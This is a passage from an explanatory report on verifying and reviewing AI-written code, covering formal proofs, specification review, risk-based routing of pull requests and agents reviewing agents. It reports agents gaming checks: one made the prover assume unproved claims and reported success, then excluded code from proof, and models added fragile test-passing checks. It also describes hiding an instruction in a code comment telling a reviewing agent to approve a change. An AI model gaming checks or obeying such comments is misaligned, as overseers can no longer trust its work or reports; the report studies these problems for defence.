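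None of these three rules requires the program to forward anything, so a program that blocked every message would satisfy them all, just as the empty list counts as ordered. The third gate rules out this case by requiring the system to prove that at least one message gets through. But a program that forwarded one permitted message and dropped all the others would still pass that part of the gate. The system would discover this gap only if it happened to plant a bug that drops permitted messages, or to derive an example in which a permitted message must arrive.

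The line counts in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the 90% saving. Hickey plans to use line counts as a proxy for attention, but they are a poor measure of review effort, especially when the remaining lines are dense logic. An experiment on whether software engineers can read these specifications has not started.

The extra cost of generating proofs is better established. Having an agent specify and verify its own code raised the cost for all five Rust software components tested. The increase was below 40% for three of them, and the most expensive cost 2.9 times as much as without verification. The test used one model and three runs per condition. Hickey reports that one public project uses automatic gates of this kind daily, but the new language and compiler that would complete the system are still proposals.

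### What 49,280 proofs missed

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) describes a much larger practical trial. AI agents at the German company secunet wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proofs. They produced encryption functions, programs for secure connections and a chat client. A tool called GNATprove broke the claims about the code into 49,280 proof obligations, such as showing that a particular calculation can't overflow, and all were proved. About a tenth of the obligations concerned a data structure that a person had written.

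The supervisor wrote no code or proofs. One encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable version. Philipp's overall estimate that supervision takes 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand is very rough, because this is a single comparison.

The number of obligations also doesn't indicate how much of the software's behaviour the proofs cover. For a few components, including the encryption algorithm AES, GNATprove showed that the code computes the right result. For the newer encryption schemes and the communication protocols, it showed only that the code avoids run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array.

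Two serious defects remained. One was that the agent's code always packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size of FrodoKEM. The code passed every proof and even the official test examples for that size, but it failed the examples for larger sizes.

The other defect was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. SSH creates its encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

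required: hash(K, H, X, session ID)

written: hash(K, X, H, session ID)

When the agent's program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening exchange still worked because it depends only on H, but the first encrypted message failed. Nobody had specified the order of the values, so no proof obligation covered it.

Proofs about a program's results also can't show whether its running time leaks a secret key. The project used separate tools to measure timing and had the agent keep working until the code passed.

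The agents sometimes evaded the prover too. When one agent couldn't complete a proof, it added statements that made GNATprove assume the claims were true, and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from proof instead. Some exclusions are necessary, for example where a program communicates over the network, so an automatic ban would have blocked legitimate code. A person who doesn't read the implementation still needs a list of everything the proof assumes or leaves out.

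### What Anthropic and Theorem proved about 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced proofs about existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, and Claude wrote the proofs.

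EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. The core of the Rocq proof assistant checked the proofs.

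*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes more proof text than anyone could review, but nobody needs to review it if the proof checker works properly. The basic requirement is also the same for every program, so a person has to understand it only once. This is close to the best case for reviewing a specification instead of an implementation, because it's easy to agree that a library shouldn't crash.

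Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site. One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some of the proofs therefore apply only to the repaired code. Claude couldn't complete the proofs for some other test programs. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing the specifications for those programs.

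The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never use, or the same library compiled for a different kind of processor. In late October, Leip (2026) announced in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* a proof covering a complete Linux program compiled for x86, the kind of processor most desktop computers and servers use. Proving properties of the compiled program means people don't have to trust the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions. Philipp's proofs are about source code, so a compiler bug could undermine them.

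A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger failures that automated tools detect. For example, the online shop wouldn't crash if it showed a contractor someone else's invoice. The project with Theorem went further in one case, where OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard. The proof was possible because the standard already defined the right result.

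### Whether the specification matches what people want

Most requests to a coding agent come without a published standard, so somebody has to write the specification. If the agent writes it, the proof may be about the wrong thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a study of AI systems that translate mathematics into formal statements. The original claim, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, was deliberately wrong, since the right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. The system declared x to be a natural number (a non-negative whole number), but no such number makes 3ˣ equal 5. Anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable. A gate like Hickey's would catch this by requiring an example that meets the condition.

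In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The proof software accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% expressed the original statement. Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, which sells help with this problem, but the failure rates come from academic studies.

A model can also differ from the code it is supposed to describe. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps copies of its data consistent, it produced essentially the model from the appendix of a well-known paper. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Proofs about the actual code, such as Philipp's and Anthropic's, avoid this problem.

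Agents can also prove a claim for easy inputs only. Zhai and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a simple loop that adds numbers up to N. In two of three attempts, the model proved its claim only for N of zero or below. The researchers needed a separate check that the claim covered the required inputs.

Zhai and colleagues then tested whether AI could find such gaps. They built 12 pairs of packages, each containing a program, a specification and a proof. One package in every pair had a defect, but all 24 proofs passed. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, audited the packages. It identified all 12 defective ones and accepted all 12 good ones. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 76%. The researchers also planted the defects themselves, and defects that agents introduce by accident may be harder to spot.

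### Whether people can read it

Specification-first review would fail if engineers approved wrong specifications as readily as correct ones. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about what the function returns. Participants had to assume the function was correct and judge whether the assertion described it accurately.

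They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, so they caught errors about as often as they would have by guessing. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds.

If 10 of every 100 assertions are wrong, such reviewers will approve about 67 of the 90 correct ones and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. Of the approved assertions, 7% will be wrong, compared with 10% before the review. The reviewers will also reject 23 correct assertions.

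One of the paper's examples is a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion for this function compares only unequal numbers, so when the function correctly returns true for the list [2, 2], the assertion rejects the result. The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns false.

Explanations in plain English didn't help overall. With poor explanations, participants were more confident than with no explanation and less accurate than with good ones. A tool that translates formal specifications into English could therefore make reviewers more confident in their approvals without making those approvals any safer.

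The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, and participants judged functions they hadn't asked for. An engineer who knows what the software should do may notice more. But the assertions were mostly short Python expressions about ten-line functions, and a specification for a real system is likely to be harder to read.

The TiCoder study suggests that concrete examples may work better. A review tool could look for surprising outputs that a specification allows and show them to the engineer. If the tool reported that sorting [3, 1, 3] may return an empty list, almost anyone would notice that the specification is missing a requirement.

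### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

Developers rarely write tests before they ask an agent for code, so the agent usually writes both. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that such tests no longer count as independent evidence, and that checking them as well as the code shifts the user's effort instead of reducing it.

If an agent wrongly treats contractors as support staff, it can build that mistake into both the access check and its test. Aporia's tests for each decision have the same weakness. Goel and colleagues measured agents' tests by introducing bugs into code the agent had already written, so their results don't show whether the tests would catch a misunderstanding present in the original code.

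A proof checker is independent in the narrower sense that it applies fixed rules to a proof, regardless of who wrote it. It can't determine whether the agent chose the right property to prove.

An agent can also write code to fit tests that somebody else supplied. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious security vulnerabilities. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a vulnerability, or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause.

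The best evidence therefore comes from a source unlikely to share the agent's mistake. In Philipp's project, official test examples exposed the FrodoKEM fault and OpenSSH exposed the swapped values. For a rewrite, a team can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference. A second agent helps less if it uses the same model or reads the same ambiguous request.

It also helps if a person approves a test before the agent writes the code and the agent can't change the test afterwards. Hickey proposes locking specifications in this way. Wang and colleagues similarly consider a test worthwhile when it records a requirement once, so that nobody has to verify that requirement again. A test checking that contractors can't open invoices might take a minute to review and then protect the rule through hundreds of later changes.

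### Which software suits this approach

The method works best when software has a narrow interface and a precise definition of the right result, and when failure would be serious. Hickey recommends starting with code that reads network messages, cryptography, access rules and simple virtual devices. For large older systems whose parts depend closely on each other, Hickey advises keeping the existing language and using whatever verification tools it has.

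Proofs used to be practical for even fewer projects because they took so much effort. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code whose proof took experts years to write. AI greatly reduces the work of writing proofs, but choosing what to prove still takes knowledge of the software and its users.

In the online shop, the rule about who can open an invoice is a good candidate for proof, because a team could state it in a few lines and try to prove that no path through the program violates it. People would still need to review the invoice page, because no specification settles whether customers will find it easy to use. Philipp likewise left people to judge whether the chat client's interface was smooth and acceptable to look at, and whether the system's overall structure was sound.

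People disagree more about maintainability. In Philipp's project, the agent repeated the FrodoKEM code for different sizes instead of sharing it, and some comments didn't match the code. Hickey argues that repetition stops mattering once agents generate the code from a specification and people no longer edit it. This argument requires a specification that covers everything people care about, and FrodoKEM's proofs covered only run-time errors. Until specifications are that complete, people will sometimes have to look for a fault in the code itself and then check every copy.

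## Choosing which changes a person must review

Even with good tests and proofs, people must judge some changes, but few teams have the time to judge them all. Risk routing means sending changes to different levels of checking according to the harm they could do. In the online shop, a new button colour might go live after automatic checks alone, while a change to who can open invoices waits for a person to review it.

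### From classification to audit

Deciding which changes a person must review starts with classifying each change by the harm it could do, how easily the team could reverse it, and how new that kind of change is to the team. The team can change a button back in minutes, but it can't undo a leak of invoices after someone has read them. Replacing the payment provider is risky partly because the team has never done it and doesn't know what usually goes wrong.

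The change then goes through automatic checks, such as tests, security scans and, often, an AI review. The router approves low-risk changes that pass, sends a random sample of them to a person anyway, and escalates everything else. Afterwards, the team audits the approved changes by counting how many it had to revert and how many caused incidents.

Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes how Customer.io, which sends messages for other businesses, classifies changes. The system first measures complexity, such as the number of files and components involved, then raises the rating if the change touches a sensitive area like permissions. It considers tests and rollback plans only after these steps, because tests can make people more confident in a 500-line reorganisation but don't make it simpler. Changes to architecture or infrastructure always go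 to a person.

Adams and colleagues describe a more elaborate router at Meta, called RADAR, which handles changes according to their source. If a fixed script makes the same edit everywhere, people approve the script once, and its changes need no further review. For changes from Meta's AI maintenance agent, RADAR checks the record of the standing instructions that produced them. Those instructions must have caused no production incidents and few reverts or rejections over the past 60 days. A daily cap limits how many changes each set of instructions can merge.

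The agent's changes must then pass three checks. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code covered by financial-reporting law. A machine-learning model predicts how likely each change is to cause an incident, and only the safest 50% qualify if the instructions have a strong record, or the safest 20% otherwise. Finally, a language model reads the code and must put every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Approved changes wait for a set time before merging so a person can still reject them. For changes written by people, the default limit is the safest 5%, and some of these go live immediately and get a human review afterwards.

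Somebody also has to control the router. Stark writes that at the company Ona, any change to the criteria or the AI reviewer's instructions needs approval from the head of product design and engineering. Switching AI models counts as a change too, which is sensible because a new model may approve different code changes.

A router trained on past approvals learns what reviewers accept, so if they have been accepting faulty changes, it will learn to accept them too. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that models can predict quite accurately at submission whether a project will accept a pull request, but are much worse at predicting how much review it will need. The paper recommends using such predictions only as advice.

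### When a review is worth its cost

A human review pays for itself if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the change contains a serious defect the automatic checks missed, and d is the chance that the reviewer finds it. L is the loss if the defect reaches customers, and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose a review costs $40, the reviewer finds half of all serious defects, and each missed defect costs $20,000. If the probability p that a change contains a serious defect is 0.5%, a review prevents an average loss of 0.005 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $50, so it pays. If p is 0.1%, it prevents only $10 and doesn't. The break-even point is p = 40 / (0.5 × 20,000) = 0.4%.

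| Change | p | d | L | Average loss prevented | Worth $40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New checkout feature | 0.5% | 0.5 | $20,000 | $50 | Yes |
| Routine checkout change | 0.1% | 0.5 | $20,000 | $10 | No |
| Routine change to access rules | 0.1% | 0.5 | $2,000,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| New checkout feature, tired reviewer | 0.5% | 0.3 | $20,000 | $30 | No |

The high loss in the third row explains why routers usually send changes to security or payments to a person, however small they are.

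Who wrote the change can also matter. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they were to accept, without asking for an explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For every kind of change, respondents who were less willing to accept the AI-written version outnumbered those who were more willing. The gap was smallest for added tests (81 against 39) and largest for refactoring (146 against 21). This caution has some basis, since Xia and Miller found that agent-written lines were corrected at a 49% higher rate. If serious defects follow the same pattern, a change with a p of 0.3% when a person writes it would have a p of about 0.45% when an agent does, and would then be worth reviewing.

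Nobody knows p for a single change, so a team has to estimate it for groups of changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which Meta's risk model flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 out of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, the 1,000 flagged changes contain six of them, so p is 0.6%. The other 9,000 contain four, so p is about 0.04%. With the figures above, reviewing the flagged changes would cost $40,000 and prevent $60,000 in losses, while reviewing the rest would cost $360,000 and prevent $40,000.

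### What the rule leaves out

In that example, four of the ten harmful changes still go through without human review. Kamalı and colleagues call misclassification a potentially critical drawback of routing and suggest adding a second check on the routing decisions. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web-hosting company's classifier labels 92% of security-related changes as high-risk. The other 8% could skip review, although Vercel also requires a person to review any change to protected files or to 100 or more files.

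Random audits are slow to find misclassified changes. If 0.4% of approved changes have a serious defect and auditors find half of those, each audit has a 0.2% chance of finding one. A team would need about 1,500 audits with no findings to be 95% confident that the true rate of serious defects is below 0.4%. Audits are more useful for discovering which kinds of change the router gets wrong.

The rule also treats each change separately. This works for any number of unrelated changes, because the effort of review and the loss it prevents grow in proportion, but it can miss changes that are harmless alone and harmful together. One change might let support staff open every invoice, and another might give some business customers support accounts. Each could look safe to a reviewer who doesn't know about the other. Small changes can also gradually make code harder to maintain. GitHub's *Agent pull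 requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites a January 2026 study that found agent-written changes introduce more redundant code than human-written ones. To catch such problems, a team would have to review a whole area of the code from time to time.

The chance of finding a defect, d, falls as reviewers tire. In the last row of the table, the rule recommends skipping the review because the reviewer is too tired to do it well. It would be better to remove harmless changes from the queue so that the reviewer is more alert for the checkout feature. The decision to review a harmless change should therefore account for the defects that people miss elsewhere because of it.

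Vercel's experience partly supports this. After it stopped requiring review for low-risk changes, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. The share of reviews of high-risk changes that raised security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But the share of high-risk changes that were rubber-stamped barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%, so a lighter load didn't make every reviewer more careful.

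Finally, the rule ignores what reviewers learn. If that knowledge is worth K to the team, a change is worth reviewing when p × d × L + K > c. The routine checkout change would meet this condition if K were more than $30. That seems unlikely for a reworded button, but quite possible if only one person on the team understands the code. Adams and colleagues report that the loss of shared knowledge at Meta is currently worth accepting because the automatically reviewed changes are unlike typical human-reviewed ones. They warn that this could change as automation expands.

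### Results from companies that skip human review

Several companies now let AI approve low-risk changes and have published the results.

| Company | Changes merged automatically | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 331,720 | Changes that RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes |
| Vercel | 671 | No reverts |
| Customer.io | More than 500 in three months | No production incidents |
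| Intercom | More than 100 in a pilot | No reverts |

Meta's numbers are by far the largest, but RADAR is designed to pick the safest changes. In the example with Meta's risk model, the flagged changes cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the others, before any review. RADAR selects more strictly than that, so selection alone could explain much of the fiftyfold difference. A more informative footnote appears to say that experts examined the incidents and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, d was close to zero for these changes, and reviewing them would have wasted money.

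Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 3.3 or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of 70% or 77%.

Vercel ran the most careful rollout. In the first phase, its classifier labelled every pull request without affecting the process. In the second, engineers could see the labels and dispute them. Low-risk changes stopped needing a person's review only in the third phase. Vercel decided in advance to end the experiment if the revert rate exceeded three times its usual 1.7%, rollbacks tripled, or the team turned against it.

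None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review had to be reverted, compared with two of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. That difference could easily be due to chance. The reviews were also voluntary, so engineers may have asked for them on the trickier changes. The sample is small for such rare events. If 0.4% of unreviewed changes needed reverting, there would still be a 7% chance of seeing none among 671.

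The only rollback linked to an incident during Vercel's experiment came from a change that the classifier had correctly labelled high-risk. A person reviewed and approved it. Sending risky changes to a person only helps if the reviewer finds the problem.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI approves more than 19% of the customer-support company's pull requests without a human reviewer. The AI reviewer refuses large changes, which encourages engineers to split them. Intercom also reports reverting 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code and 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates provide little evidence about whether AI approval is safe, because they group changes by who wrote them rather than who approved them, and people may give AI the easier tasks. The pilot's 100 changes without a revert aren't strong evidence either, since there would be a 13% chance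 of that result even if 2% of changes needed reverting.

The evidence for faster merging is stronger. At Vercel, the average time from when a change is ready for review to when it merges fell from 29 hours to 10.9. At Customer.io, AI-approved changes take a median of 33 minutes to merge, compared with 3.5 hours for all changes before the system existed, but the approved changes are simpler than average. Ona introduced automatic approval at the same time as it changed how it assigns reviewers, so its results can't be attributed to either change alone.

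All these reports come from the companies themselves, and a company whose experiment went badly would be less likely to write about it. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes a similar system and credits Intercom as one of two companies that published the approach first. The results support skipping human review for carefully selected changes at companies with good tests and fast rollbacks. They don't show how far a company could extend the practice before defects increased.

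### The case for ending mandatory human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) proposes merging most changes without human approval, including ordinary features and bug fixes. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and code for which a named person is legally responsible. The argument has three premises and draws on published evidence rather than a new experiment.

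The first argument is that agents can serve every goal of review, including spreading knowledge, at lower cost. Monperrus points out that agents went from resolving under 2% of the real GitHub issues in the SWE-bench benchmark to over 70% in about two years. Agents can also consider the whole file, its tests and its history at once, and they don't get tired.

But fixing a reported bug is a different task from finding an unreported one. *The End of Code Review?* (2026), a blog post that discusses Monperrus's paper, reports that four review agents together handled only about 40% of the tasks in c-CRAB, a benchmark based on real pull requests. The agents often commented on different aspects from the human reviewers, which may explain some of the shortfall.

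Newer models do much better on small, self-contained code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which 12 current models reviewed correct and faulty versions of hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty versions, but they also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If every rejection leads to a $40 human review, false alarms cost an average of $0.80 to $23.60 per correct change, depending on the model.

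The premise is weakest on sharing knowledge within the team. An agent can explain a change on request, but the team learns nothing unless someone asks for the explanation and reads it. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring. Both take up human time, so the team saves less. *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review* takes the middle position that agents can replace the person who reads a diff line by line looking for defects, but the team still needs review.

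The second premise is that having agents write code and people review it neither provides assurance nor scales. Monperrus argues that people approve agents' code because it looks right and passes its tests, and that faster agents only make the review queue longer. The company He and colleagues studied fits this description fairly well, since a growing share of its changes merged without human review. However, the paper Monperrus cites to show that people rubber-stamp agents' code dates from 2015, long before coding agents.

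Newer data is mixed. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked merged pull requests in open-source projects. The share of agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review depends on whether that developer's review counts as independent. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from 3,100 articles and forum threads that the effect of agents on review depends on the team's expertise and how it organises the work. Chen and Stratton also found that firms moved people into reviewing, so review doesn't inevitably become rubber-stamping.

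Review by agents gives enough assurance only if agents catch other agents' mistakes. Even if human review gives little assurance, that doesn't mean agents will catch them.

The third premise is that human review of routine changes is no longer worth the time it takes. Monperrus cites estimates that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their time on review, and argues that human reviewers find fewer additional defects as agents improve. In the terms of the rule, c stays the same while p falls. This is plausible, and the company results are consistent with it for the changes they cover. But the paper doesn't measure how many serious defects agents miss that people would have caught, so it doesn't show which changes no longer justify human review. In a longer version of the paper, Monperrus lists comparing agents with human reviewers as a topic for future research.

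Monperrus and the companies that route changes by risk agree that people should review some changes and not others, so much of the disagreement is about where to set the threshold. A team could accept the third premise for wording and style changes but reject it for ordinary features, where the request itself may be ambiguous.

### When agents review agents

If agents replace human reviewers, a second agent is only worth adding if it finds defects that the first one misses. The chance that both miss a defect is

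P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

If two agents each miss 20% of defects and their mistakes are independent, 4% of defects get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the second agent misses half of the defects the first one missed, 10% get past both (0.2 × 0.5). If they always miss the same defects, adding the second agent leaves the figure at 20%.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI review is unreliable without an external specification because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. It cites a study in which AI-written tests mostly caught the kinds of errors AI makes, rather than the more varied errors human programmers make. It acknowledges that none of the studies it discusses directly tested one agent reviewing another's code without a specification. Monperrus also recognises the problem of shared mistakes and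 proposes requiring several different models to agree.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether reviews by two different models find more errors than two reviews by the same model. The study used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

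This supports mixing models, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song also had no raw output for the same-model reviews and excluded one run because it was unclear whether a model had produced the findings. The mixed pair still missed 43% of the errors. Song also cites an analysis of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models had more similar errors. If that holds for code review, mixing models will help less as the models improve.

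Having a different model review code can even make the code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed the solutions and rewrote them if necessary, without being able to run the code.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
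| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions to short puzzles, it fixed three and broke 13. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, it fixed 26 and broke five, but Claude did slightly better writing the solutions alone, at about half the cost. The puzzles had clear right answers, and both companies have since released stronger models, but the results still show that a reviewer's ability matters as well as its independence.

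Some teams divide a review among specialised agents. Intercom, for example, uses one agent to check whether the code matches its description and another to look for safety problems. In *Beyond Code Generation: Reliability, Verification, and Cost Economics*, Bhati (2026) warns that such agents don't automatically work together reliably. Bhati cites a benchmark in which agents cooperating on coding tasks were about 30% less successful than a single agent doing all the work.

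Agents can also share a weakness that an attacker could exploit, for example by hiding an instruction in a code comment telling the reviewing agent to approve the change. Monperrus says no defence fully solves this problem. Vercel removes invisible characters that can carry such instructions and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. Its classifier can only output "high" or "low", so a successful attack could get a change approved but couldn't make the classifier do anything else.

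### Supervision in layers

Teams can use both human review and AI review. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five practitioners and found that they combined three layers of supervision. Specifications and files of project rules guide the agent before it writes anything, automated checks then test the result, and people judge matters such as architecture and long-term maintenance.

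One interviewee said that reviewing a feature takes three to four times as long as generating it with AI, and that the team now spends two thirds of its time refining specifications. Another deliberately moves work between the layers: "If a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting", meaning automatic checks of the code's form and structure. For instance, if reviewers keep finding code that bypasses the shared access check, the team can write a rule that fails the build when code does this. Future changes then have a lower p, and reviewers no longer need to look for that problem.

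The amount of human oversight also depended on the stakes. A short-lived prototype might not need anyone to understand it line by line, while moving a database requires someone to understand every statement.

One interviewee's project had accumulated AI-written changes for months without enough people to review them. By the time the architectural problems became visible, the team had to rebuild a major feature from scratch. Approving changes individually as low-risk could produce the same result, because the damage came from many changes together. Automatic checks might not have prevented it, since another interviewee said such checks often can't judge architectural trade-offs.

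Stolze and Strässle also drew on a survey of 50 computer science alumni from late 2025. Only 13 used files of project rules to guide their AI tools, and 24 said their organisation had clear guidelines for AI use. The study describes what a few teams do and can't show whether layered supervision reduces defects. One of the five interviewees is also a co-author, although the main author settled the themes before the interviewee joined.

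### Actions that never appear in the diff

While working on a task, an agent might delete data, read a password file or send information to an outside service without leaving any trace in the finished diff. Routing code changes doesn't cover such actions, so coding tools often ask the developer for permission before taking them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet or other connected tools.

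Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code were hardly more careful about approving agents' actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, since people who use agents more might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

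Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing and security explained only 2.1%. Risk routing would need an agent's freedom to depend mainly on what it is doing. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions instead of leaving them to individual habits.

The survey records what people say they do, and approving a familiar command without studying it can be reasonable. Wu and colleagues did not recruit a random sample, and they discarded 380 of the 583 responses, many because people had answered too quickly. The survey is therefore better evidence that careful code review and careful action approval are separate habits than of how common either habit is.

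Asking for permission more often probably wouldn't solve the problem, because people tend to pay less attention to repeated warnings. Wu and colleagues suggest letting low-risk actions proceed automatically, asking about risky ones and forbidding some entirely. When asking for approval, the tool would preview what will change. They also recommend keeping a log for people to review alongside the code, which only 20% of the respondents did, and letting them undo an agent's actions. An agent could then run tests without asking, but would need permission to change the shop's live database and would have to save a copy first.

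## Presenting the remaining changes to the reviewer

How a review tool presents a change affects what a human reviewer notices. The tool can rearrange the code, for example by grouping related edits, or add AI-written summaries, warnings, comments and fixes. All of these direct the reviewer's attention to some parts of the change, so they can also draw it away from others.

### File order

Most review tools, including GitHub's, list changed files alphabetically, and most developers start reading at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests. But the correlation was weak, and the files at the top might have had more problems.

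To rule that out, they asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review the same five short files. The first and last files each contained a planted defect, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants. In one file, customers at membership level 2 should have received a discount, but the code gave it only to customers above that level. When this file came first, 61% of participants found the defect, compared with 36% when it came last. The paper reports this 25-percentage-point drop as 64% lower odds, which is easy to misread as 64% fewer people finding the defect.

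The other defect doubled the shipping cost for British addresses. When it was in the first file, 52% found it, compared with 43% when it was in the last, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters of them said a defect's position had not affected whether they found it, so reviewers probably won't correct for file order on their own.

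Alphabetical order is particularly unhelpful for agent-written changes because test files tend to come last. If an agent deletes the word "not" from the test that keeps contractors out of invoices, the reviewer will probably reach that edit when they are least attentive. Fregnan and colleagues suggest showing the most problematic files first, or having the author say where to start. The last file should be one where a missed fault would do little harm.

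### Groups and graphs

A tool can also group edits by purpose, so that the reviewer can judge one purpose at a time without working out which edits belong together. For the invoice request, one group might contain the access check and its tests, and another the new page for support staff. But if the tool wrongly puts the access check under "clean-up", the reviewer may skim it. Faults caused by interactions between groups are also harder to see. There is little evidence that grouping helps people find defects, and splitting a change into two pull requests did not help them do so in the experiment by di Biase and colleagues.

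Groups contain only code that changed, so the refund page won't appear in any group if the agent didn't edit it, even though it relies on the access check. A tool that traces what a change could affect would include the page. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes a small experiment by Hanam and colleagues in which 11 professionals and students reviewed JavaScript code with and without such a tool. With the tool, they worked quickly and found more bugs.

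In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried showing developers a graph of the whole project. A language model divides the project into about eight modules by function and draws labelled arrows to show how they work together. When the coding agent edits something, the graph marks the affected modules, and the developer can click on them for details.

Sixteen developers used the same coding agent to add features to a text-formatting program in three 15-minute tasks. Eight had the graph and a chat window, and the other eight had only the chat window. Everyone completed the tasks, and the groups understood their new features about equally well, with median scores of 6.0 out of 16 with the graph and 5.5 without it.

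The two groups seemed to understand different things, however. Each group earned 44 points on these questions. The group with the graph earned 37 of them for relationships between components and seven for knowing exactly where the code was, while the group with only the chat earned 27 and 17. In such a small study, this difference could be due to chance. The difference in pace was clearer. Developers with only the chat took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with the graph took about the same time throughout.

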